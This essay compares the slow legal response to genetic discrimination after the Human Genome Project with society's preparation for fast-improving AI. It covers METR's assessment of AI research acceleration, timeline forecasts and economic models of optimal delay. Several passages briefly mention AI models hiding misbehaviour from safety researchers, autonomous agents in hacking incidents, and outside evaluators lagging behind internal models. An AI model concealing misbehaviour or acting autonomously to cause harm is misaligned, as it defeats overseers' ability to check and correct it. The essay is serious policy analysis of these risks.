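The project would likely have sped up somewhat even without competition. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) describes a year and a half of planning, which must have begun before Venter's announcement. The pilot projects had also cut the cost of sequencing to between 20 and 30 cents a base, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. The second change to the draft is harder to explain without Celera, and The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* describes private efforts as "nipping at its heels".

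NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that the finished sequence covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes, with fewer than one error in 10,000 letters. It had fewer than 400 gaps, down from about 150,000 in the draft. The same source gives the cost as $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against a forecast of about $3 billion. The Department of Energy's yearly figures for the United States from 1988 to 2003 add up to $3.8 billion, mostly in later dollars, which were worth less than 1991 dollars.

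For anyone preparing society, the draft sequence mattered more than the finished one, because researchers could already use it to find genes. Legislators who had expected a usable sequence in 2005 had one in 2000. Researchers had identified fewer than 100 human disease genes when the project began in 1990. By April 2003 they had identified more than 1,400, each of which could become the basis for a genetic test.

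The programme received a fixed 5 percent of NIH's genome budget, so its funding grew with spending on the science. That share was about $11 million in 1998 and about $19 million in 2003. But the programme had no deadlines of its own to move up. The sequencing goals for 1998 to 2003 specified quantities and dates. The five ELSI goals for the same years, as Dolan and colleagues list them, begin with "examine" or "explore", and none sets a date for a safeguard to be in place.

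### The protections and their dates

| Year | Sequencing | Protection against genetic discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | Project begins | ELSI grants under way |
| 1996 | Pilot sequencing begins | Federal health insurance law with a genetic clause |
| 2000 | Working draft | Presidential order covering federal employees |
| 2003 | Finished sequence | Laws in more than 40 states |
| 2008 | | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act |

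NHGRI offered the state laws as proof that ELSI research had informed policy, and said that many of them used model language from that research. The institute was praising its own programme, and did not say how many laws used the language or which clauses they took from it. The laws also missed a large group of workers, because many big American employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely exempts these employers' health plans from state insurance rules.

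Some state laws had another weakness. Clayton wrote that legislatures had learned they could not protect patients just by keeping DNA test results from insurers, because a family history can reveal as much. A woman whose mother, aunts and sisters had breast cancer at a young age may well be at risk, whatever her own test shows.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 stopped group health plans from treating a genetic prediction as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill, and from excluding a member of the group on genetic grounds. An insurer could still charge the whole group more, and people who bought their own policies got much less protection. Dolan and colleagues link the genetic clause to the ELSI insurance task force, whose recommendations had gone into the failed health bill of 1993. If they are right, the programme helped get a genetic protection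 into federal law within about six years of its first grants.

In February 2000 President Clinton forbade federal agencies to use genetic information in hiring or promotion. He could do this by executive order, without Congress, but the order did not protect people who worked for private employers.

Congresswoman Louise Slaughter introduced a federal bill against genetic discrimination in health insurance in 1995. The Senate passed a broader bill by 95 votes to none in 2003 and by 98 to none in 2005. The House of Representatives did not pass it either time, and business groups opposed it there as unnecessary and likely to cause lawsuits. The House passed a version in 2007, and President George W. Bush signed the Act in May 2008. Its employment rules took effect in November 2009.

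So for at least the last five years, the law was held up by the political obstruction Kitcher had described, not by ignorance. Senators agreed unanimously on the remedy and still could not get it enacted. This counts against the idea that a longer schedule or a larger ethics budget would have produced the law much sooner. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly chaired the working group after Andrews, suggested in 1996 splitting the money 50:50 between the science and its social consequences. That might have paid for better research on problems nobody understood, but it would not have won votes in the House.

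The delay also shows how long a conditional halt could have lasted. If Congressman Obey had insisted in 1990 that genome research wait for a law protecting genetic information, and Congress had moved no faster than it did, the research would have waited eighteen years. A halt might have hurried Congress, since biologists and drug companies would have lobbied hard for the law. But it might equally have given the project's opponents a reason to block the law.

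### What the Act covers and what it leaves out

The 2008 Act bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. Employers with at least 15 workers may not use it in hiring, firing or promotion, and in most cases may not ask for it. The Act's definition of genetic information includes family medical history and relatives' test results. That closes the loophole Clayton identified, which suggests that Congress learned from the states' experiments.

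The Act does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, or to schools or mortgage lenders. Its employment rules do not protect members of the armed forces or people who work for very small firms. It also covers genetic risk but not illness itself, so a woman with a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer has its protection only until she develops cancer, and then has to rely on other laws. The Affordable Care Act filled this gap for health insurance from 2014, when it stopped insurers from charging sick people more.

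There was a serious reason to leave out life and long-term care insurance. People who learn that they are likely to fall ill have an incentive to buy more cover, and if the insurer cannot ask about that risk, everyone else's premiums rise. A country can avoid this problem in health insurance by covering everyone, but it is harder to argue that everyone should have a large life insurance policy.

Some states have gone further. In 2011 California extended protection to housing, mortgage lending and other areas, and in 2020 Florida barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results.

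### How often discrimination happened

In the best-known case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railroad early in 2001 to stop it from testing the DNA of workers who had filed injury claims for carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve problem in the wrist. The company had been testing them without their consent, looking for a rare genetic defect that might explain the injuries. Within about two months it agreed to stop, and in 2002 it settled for $2.2 million, shared among 36 employees. The commission had sued under the disability law of 1990, so existing law ended the practice seven years before the new Act. But because the company settled, no court ruled on whether that law covered genetic tests.

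Clayton mentions another case from the same period. Terri Seargent had no symptoms of her inherited deficiency, but she needed expensive medicine. She successfully argued that her employer had fired her unlawfully because of the diagnosis.

Few such cases came to light. While Congress was considering the federal law, its supporters could cite little documented discrimination. They argued instead that fear of discrimination kept people from taking genetic tests or joining research.

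Complaints under the 2008 Act have also been few. For most of the 2010s the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received roughly 200 to 350 charges of genetic discrimination a year, well under 1 percent of its total. Some of these did not involve DNA tests. The commission's first lawsuit under the Act, in 2013, was against a fabric distributor that had asked a job applicant about her family's medical history. Complaints miss some discrimination, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason and many workers have never heard of the Act. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be small for a workforce of about 150 million.

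### Success, exaggeration or luck?

Supporters of the programme can argue that it worked, since scholars identified the danger early, doctors introduced tests cautiously, states legislated, and the harm stayed small. This argument is fairly persuasive about the quality of the preparation, because the 2008 Act is better drafted than the early state laws. But it does not explain why so little went wrong before 2008, when American workers and patients had only partial protection.

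A sceptic would say the danger was never large. Clayton pointed out that most Americans had health cover through an employer or the government, so they were in no immediate danger of losing it over a test result. Insurers also had little to gain from using the results. Customers often change insurer within a few years, so if a gene makes someone ill twenty years later, another company will probably pay. Most genes linked to common diseases change the risk only slightly. Huntington's disease is an exception. Nearly everyone with the faulty gene eventually falls ill, so a life insurer has a strong reason to ask about it. Even exaggerated fears do harm if they keep people away from tests that would help them.

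Medicine also changed slowly, though nobody had planned that. The project's goal for 2003 was to sequence DNA at no more than 25 cents a base. At that price, sequencing one person's three billion bases would cost $750 million, so no insurer was going to demand an applicant's genome. By NHGRI's later estimates, the cost was still around $10 million in 2007 and fell below $10,000 within about five years, so cheap sequencing arrived just after the Act. Collins himself wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals.

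Luck probably explains most of why passing the law late did so little damage, but the sceptic has a point, because laboratories had been selling tests for the main breast cancer genes since 1996 and few documented cases of discrimination followed in the twelve years before the Act. Still, nobody could have known in 1990 that few common illnesses would be as predictable as Huntington's, or that sequencing a person would stay out of reach until 2008. If many had been that predictable and sequencing had come sooner, Americans would have gone without full federal protection for years when they badly needed it. The good outcome is therefore weak evidence that proceeding was a safe choice.

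### Problems few people foresaw

In April 2018 police in California arrested a former police officer for a series of murders and rapes from the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a free website where hobbyists compare their DNA to find relatives. The man had never given the site a sample, but the profile matched some of his distant cousins, and genealogists built family trees from those matches until they identified him.

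The ELSI programme's 1990 list of topics included fairness in the criminal justice system, privacy, and who owns and controls genetic information. Its planners could hardly have foreseen that millions of people would pay to have their own DNA read and then post the results online. Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 60 percent of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer in a database of 1.28 million people. With a database only a few times larger, nearly everyone in that group would have such a match.

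This weakens the consent of the person tested, a safeguard on which much of genetic ethics depends. One person's decision to join a website can expose hundreds of relatives who never agreed to it. The 2008 Act does not protect them from this, because it governs employers and health insurers.

It also does not help when genetic data is sold. The testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the DNA data of about 15 million customers among its assets. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought it for $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policy, but no federal genetic privacy law would have required a less scrupulous buyer to do the same.

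The 1990 list included gene patents, but the working group paid them too little attention and left them to others. Companies patented thousands of human genes before the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. Dolan and colleagues note that ELSI findings had fed into an advisory committee's report that became part of the evidence in the case. The research was therefore useful, but only some twenty years after the dispute that helped drive Watson out.

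The response to police searches was quicker. GEDmatch changed its rules in May 2019 so that police could search only the profiles of users who had agreed to it, and the Justice Department issued an interim policy for its own investigators that autumn. In 2021, three years after the arrest, Maryland passed a law that requires a judge's approval, though it binds only investigators in that state. Congress took far longer to act on a danger it had been discussing since before 1990.

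## Does AI leave society as much time to prepare as genetics did?

Americans waited about eighteen years for a federal law against genetic discrimination and came to little harm in the meantime. Society will probably have less time to prepare for AI, because competing companies set the pace of development, people can use a new model the day it comes out, and AI systems now help to build their successors. It is very uncertain how much less time there will be, because the main forecasts disagree by more than twenty years.

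### AI and genome sequencing compared

Congress voted on the genome project's budget every year, so a legislator who wanted more preparation could demand it at a hearing, as Obey did in 1990. AI companies fund their own research, so a legislature has no grant to withhold and would have to pass a law instead. The genome project was also well under way when Celera began competing with it in 1998, whereas several companies are already racing to develop frontier AI.

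Outsiders can also see less of AI research than they could of the genome project. From 1996 the public genome laboratories tried to post new DNA sequences online within a day, so anyone could follow their progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most AI research happens inside the frontier companies, which makes it hard for policymakers to tell how fast it is going. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, Anthropic's pace had not changed, although the acceleration is clear once unreleased models are counted.

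A DNA sequence does nothing until somebody acts on it, so Congress could prevent much of the harm by restricting what insurers and employers could do with it. Much of the harm from AI also depends on people acting on its output, and a law can prohibit an employer from rejecting applicants because of a model's output as easily as it can prohibit rejecting them over a gene. But Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish such harms from those in which the system's own sequence of actions is a large part of the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous AI agents. Courts can punish the company that runs such an agent, but they can't deter the agent, so somebody also has to build technical safeguards and get them working before the agent has access to real systems.

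Genetic discoveries took years to put into use. The test for cystic fibrosis became reliable about four years after researchers found the gene, and doctors then had to test each patient separately. With AI, most of the delay comes before the model is finished. A company can then run many copies without repeating the training, although each copy needs computing power. The company's researchers can start using the model before the public has heard of it. Most other firms adopt AI much more slowly, so the rest of society still has some time to prepare.

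Both genetics and AI can lead to mistakes that are impossible to reverse, so genetics is not clearly safer in this respect. An insurer can reinstate a customer it dropped over a genetic test, and an AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But nobody can recall a DNA profile that has spread online, or a model once other people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A leaked profile mostly exposes one person and their relatives, while a dangerous model could help its users harm strangers.

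The clearest difference is that AI speeds up its own development. The human reference sequence made later sequencing easier, since laboratories could match new fragments against it instead of assembling each genome from scratch. But engineers still had to invent better sequencing machines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AI research, AI systems can already contribute to some extent to proposing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results.

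Faster work on one of these steps doesn't necessarily shorten the whole cycle. Sienicki and Sienicki note that somebody has to confirm that a proposed improvement works, and that experiments, hardware production or computing budgets may still cause delays. Chan and colleagues worry that research on safety will speed up less than research on capabilities, because safety is harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers can't easily tell whether a new safety method has worked. Preparation done in parallel with development would then fall behind it, even if both kinds of research used the same AI tools.

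The Human Genome Project is still a useful guide to the politics of preparing for AI. The House held up the bill against genetic discrimination for years after the Senate had passed it unanimously. Congress could delay an AI bill in the same way, even with good foresight and a preparation budget that grew with the technology, as the ELSI programme's did.

### How fast AI is improving

One widely used measure of AI's progress is the length of the tasks that a model can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, it published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the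 estimated task lengths for recent models by up to 20 percent.

Later estimates suggest slightly slower growth. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time for task length at 4 to 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months if a model has to succeed 80 percent of the time. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

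*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep raising that share once it is large. METR's chart may not show such a slowdown, because in May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best model had already reached that length.

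Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks have clear right answers, while real work is messier. He cites data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI, where it completes much shorter tasks than on benchmarks. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is good evidence against reading the benchmark figures literally. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which had not released comparable data.

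Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines whether the company is improving its models faster than before and whether AI is the reason. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies have given it free use of their models.

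METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Estimates from Lorica, The Indian Express and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) show that the figure depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
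| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which researchers still used mostly as an assistant rather than a replacement. Employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the whole company's pace.

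The estimate may be too high. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw nothing likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

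The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above two, so it seems safer to say that Anthropic is probably close to the threshold.

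### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines because of METR's report. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened them only slightly. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

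Their reasoning starts from METR's numbers. If progress has gone from 1 to 1.9 times its old speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. They then tried several methods:

- Continuing the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
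- Continuing the growth in employees' reported productivity gives mid-2028.
- Continuing the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of their earlier model that match METR's speed-up gives a median of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a small speed-up in May.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on data from the same company. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. The forecast moved this much in three months largely because of one heavily redacted report, so it could move back again.

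The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts has a far later median forecast. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panelist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. That high bar explains why the panel's date is later than the AI Futures date for AI researchers, but not why it is so much later than the AI Futures date for automating white-collar work, which is about as demanding.

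The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is underestimating progress. So 2050 is probably too late, though this doesn't show that 2027 is right. If the panel is right, a country that began preparing now and took as long as the United States did over genetics would have its law by 2044, with a few years to spare. Most laws that legislatures start drafting today will take effect too late if Lifland and colleagues are right.

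### How long laws take

Legislatures have moved faster on AI than Congress did on genes, though they have mostly passed narrower laws.

| Law | Proposed | In force | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, employment rules | 1995 | November 2009 | About 14 years |
| EU AI Act, main high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
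| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act became law in August 2024, and its bans on a few uses applied six months later. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people for credit, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the main high-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027, and others on August 2, 2028. Europe will have had the law for more than three years before it enforces these duties, so passing a law quickly would have solved only part of the problem.

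The RAISE Act and SB 53 require less. They make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither needs a large body of technical standards. SB 53 also had a head start from a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. California took 23 months, counting from that bill.

A bill like the RAISE Act takes about 22 months to go from proposal to taking effect. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, models that can manage one-hour tasks when the bill is proposed will have been followed by models that can manage tasks of about 45 hours when it takes effect. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the later models would manage tasks of about nine hours. A model that can work 45 times as long isn't 45 times as dangerous, but the law would apply to systems its drafters had never seen.

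Less formal institutions have the same trouble. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, was meant to be annual. Nine months after the first edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an extra update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, because the length of tasks that models could do had grown from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. A report's schedule is much easier to change than a parliament's.

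Chan and colleagues point out that fast progress could also push politicians to act sooner. That might produce reforms that would otherwise have stalled, or hasty laws that are too broad or impossible to enforce. AI could also help people adapt, for instance by improving forecasts. The intervals in the table therefore show only how long legislatures have taken in the past, and a frightening enough event could make them act faster.

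### A century of change in a decade

People need time to read, argue and vote, and AI may not shorten that time much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases its case for early preparation on this difference in speed between AI development and public deliberation.

1. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.
2. The amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human amount, and will probably continue to do so after AI matches human ability.
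3. Once AI does as much thinking as people do, total research effort will grow enormously faster, enough to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.
4. Human decisions and institutions will not speed up to match.
5. Decisions that are hard to reverse will therefore arrive faster than people can properly consider them, so some of the preparation has to begin early.

The second step multiplies three trends. Developers were increasing the computing power for the largest training runs by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements to finished models added roughly another factor of three. The product is about 40, but the paper gives "more than 30x per year" because the estimates are rough.

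To illustrate step five, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". It would be as if history ran at its usual speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

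Their example of a slow institution is the American drug regulator during the pandemic. Although the agency wanted to move quickly, it had to give 15 days' public notice of advisory meetings, and its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced.

The third step is the most doubtful. More thinking speeds up mathematics and computer science, but a drug trial still has to wait for the disease to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven and would speed up least where experiments are slow or expensive. Their conclusion can hold even if progress is quite uneven, because a few fields moving ten times faster could overwhelm a legislature if they included cyberattack or weapons design.

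They also argue that people can't leave all the other problems for superintelligent AI to solve. It might help a lot, but some dangers would arrive before anyone had a trustworthy superintelligence to ask, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. One example is an agreement to share power. Companies and countries have reason to accept one as insurance while they don't yet know who will be ahead, but a clear winner would have little reason to. Kitcher's imagined vote on insurance premiums also depends on voters not knowing how they will fare.

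One objection to preparing early is that people will prepare for the wrong things, and the history so far gives it some support. The ELSI programme's planners did not foresee police searching genealogy websites, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators had to add after ChatGPT appeared. Early work can also do damage if it makes a bad rule hard to change or uses up politicians' patience.

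MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that society should prepare despite the uncertainty and stay ready to adapt. Much of what they propose would be useful whichever danger came first. They want governments to remove rules that stop officials from using advanced AI, developers to build tools that improve collective decisions, and more people to understand the possible challenges, so that they need less time to catch up in a crisis. Their reply is convincing for these measures but weaker for more specific proposals, such as early work on who may claim resources in space, where a wrong guess would waste most of the effort. Even so, the AI Act was based on a wrong guess, and the early work still gave negotiators a bill to which they could add the missing rules.

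### Why a slow response is not always a failed one

All these delays make it tempting to conclude that AI safeguards must already be failing. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why this does not follow. They write the delay as

τ_capability < τ_response

Here τ_capability is the usual time between important changes to the AI systems in use, and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. Suppose a company upgrades its agent every two months and outside evaluators need five months to study each version. The inequality holds, and the evaluators are always at least two versions behind. But if every version can read a hospital's database with no means of changing it, the same restriction stops them all from altering patient records, however capable they become. The company could also keep each new version out of the hospital until the evaluators had finished studying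 it.

In genetics, the delay has been long but there has been little harm. A delay becomes dangerous when existing restrictions fail to stop a change and people use the system anyway. Showing that this has happened requires examining the particular system and its safeguards.

Anthropic's models are an example of the inequality in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what the company said about the models it had on July 15, 2026. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the company's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.

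The review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and another in September or October. The outside review was therefore slower than the development it was meant to check. The delay did no great harm that time, because METR found no impending catastrophe among the July models, but the review does not cover the two later models.

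## What do formal models say about the best speed?

Each year of delay gives people more time to make a technology safe but also postpones any benefits. Economists and philosophers have built models to find when further waiting stops being worthwhile. Their answers range from launching almost at once to spreading adoption over sixty years. None of the models includes a rival developer that responds when another one waits.

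### A worked example

This is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer can launch a powerful AI system now or later. A launch today has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything of value. Safety work halves that chance each year, and each year of delay costs 2 percent of the value at stake. If the developer waits T years, the expected value is

V(T) = (1 − 0.10 × 2^(−T)) × 0.98^T

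The first factor is the chance that the launch goes well, and the second is the share of the value that remains after the wait. Launching today gives 0.900. Waiting one year gives 0.931, two years 0.936 and three years 0.929. The best delay is about 1.8 years, when the risk has fallen to 2.8 percent. Waiting five years is about as good as launching today, and waiting ten years is much worse, at 0.817.

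Waiting one year lowers the risk by five percentage points and loses about two percent of the value, so it is worthwhile. Waiting a third year lowers the risk by only 1.25 points more and loses nearly as much value. The answer changes greatly with the speed of the safety work or the value lost to delay.

| Time for the risk to halve | Best delay if a year costs 2% | Best delay if a year costs 0.5% |
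| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 year | 1.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 3 years | 0.9 years | 6.7 years |
| 5 years | None | 7.6 years |

If the risk takes five years to halve, the first year of waiting reduces it by only about 1.3 percentage points. That isn't worth losing 2 percent of the value, so the developer should launch at once. If waiting loses only 0.5 percent a year, the same slow safety work justifies a delay of 7.6 years. In the middle column, both fast and slow safety work lead to short delays, because fast work is soon finished and slow work achieves too little to wait for.

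If the risk started at 50 percent and halved every year, while each year of delay reduced the technology's value by 2 percent, the best delay would be 4.1 years, but the developer would still launch when the risk reached 2.8 percent. The model therefore supports a halt that ends when the risk falls to a set level rather than on a set date, provided that somebody can measure the risk.

The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes a similar calculation. It finds, to its author's surprise, that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and it raises the worry that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger, because making a launch safer also tempts people to launch sooner.

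### Waiting in order to learn

The developer in the example knows the risk, but when people don't know whether a technology is harmful, waiting has a second benefit, because they may learn enough to decide against it. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting.

Suppose a technology has a 70 percent chance of being good, which is worth 100, and a 30 percent chance of being harmful, which is worth −120. Nobody can withdraw it after launch. Launching today is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 120 = 34 on average. If waiting a year reveals which kind it is but reduces the benefits by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 on average, because people will launch the technology only if it is good. So waiting can be better even when launching today has a positive expected value.

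This result depends on two assumptions. If people learn nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 63 − 36 = 27, less than launching today. If they could withdraw a harmful technology after a year, with a loss of only 5, launching today would be worth 70 − 1.5 = 68.5, more than waiting.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have many harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" will eventually reveal them, and some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will come.

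A planner who cares about everyone adopts the technology in a sector once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The least dangerous sectors go first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The damage would be worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. Output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology and by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent with the new one. With these numbers, the paper's formula gives the following path.

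| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, except in the early years. This is partly because a more powerful technology does more damage, and partly because of discounting. The example discounts future output at 4 percent a year, so if output grows at 3.8 percent, the output of fifty years from now counts about 90 percent as much as today's. A few years' delay then gives up only a small share of the value of all future output, while an irreversible disaster can destroy a large share. The result holds only if the damage in a sector exceeds what the new technology produces there. If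 the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the most harmful uses can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

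The model's weak point is its assumption that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. It also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate either way. The only loss from waiting is therefore output, which makes delay look better than it may be. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early use might teach people more or increase the risk, and leave the question for future work. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

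### When use teaches more than waiting

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that the case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of noticing harm in the first equals the rate of adoption, so without adoption, there is no chance of noticing harm in that period.

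To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the technology brings 1 unit of benefit per period and, if it is harmful, also does 4 units of damage per period. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. The table gives the best rate of adoption in the first period.

| Chance of harm | Use teaches nothing | Use teaches and is reversible | Use teaches but is irreversible |
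| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 26% | None | Full | 47% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |

At a 30 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 units on average in the first period. But it reveals whether the technology is safe, and a 70 percent chance of a safe second period is worth 0.63 units. If people can stop, it makes sense to accept the early loss to find out. If they can't, those who would otherwise have adopted fully should hold back somewhat, and those who would have refused may do best to try the technology on a limited scale.

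When people learn about a technology in the lab rather than through its use, using it has no extra value as an experiment. Lab learning gives no reason to speed up or slow down adoption if it is reversible, but favours delay if adoption is irreversible, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

Gans thinks lab learning works where test conditions resemble those outside the lab, as with drugs and building codes. It works less well when a technology changes how people behave. A laboratory test could show that AI makes homework easier to fake, but not how schools and pupils would adapt over several years. This is another example of Collingridge's dilemma, and Gans has the stronger argument for harms of this kind.

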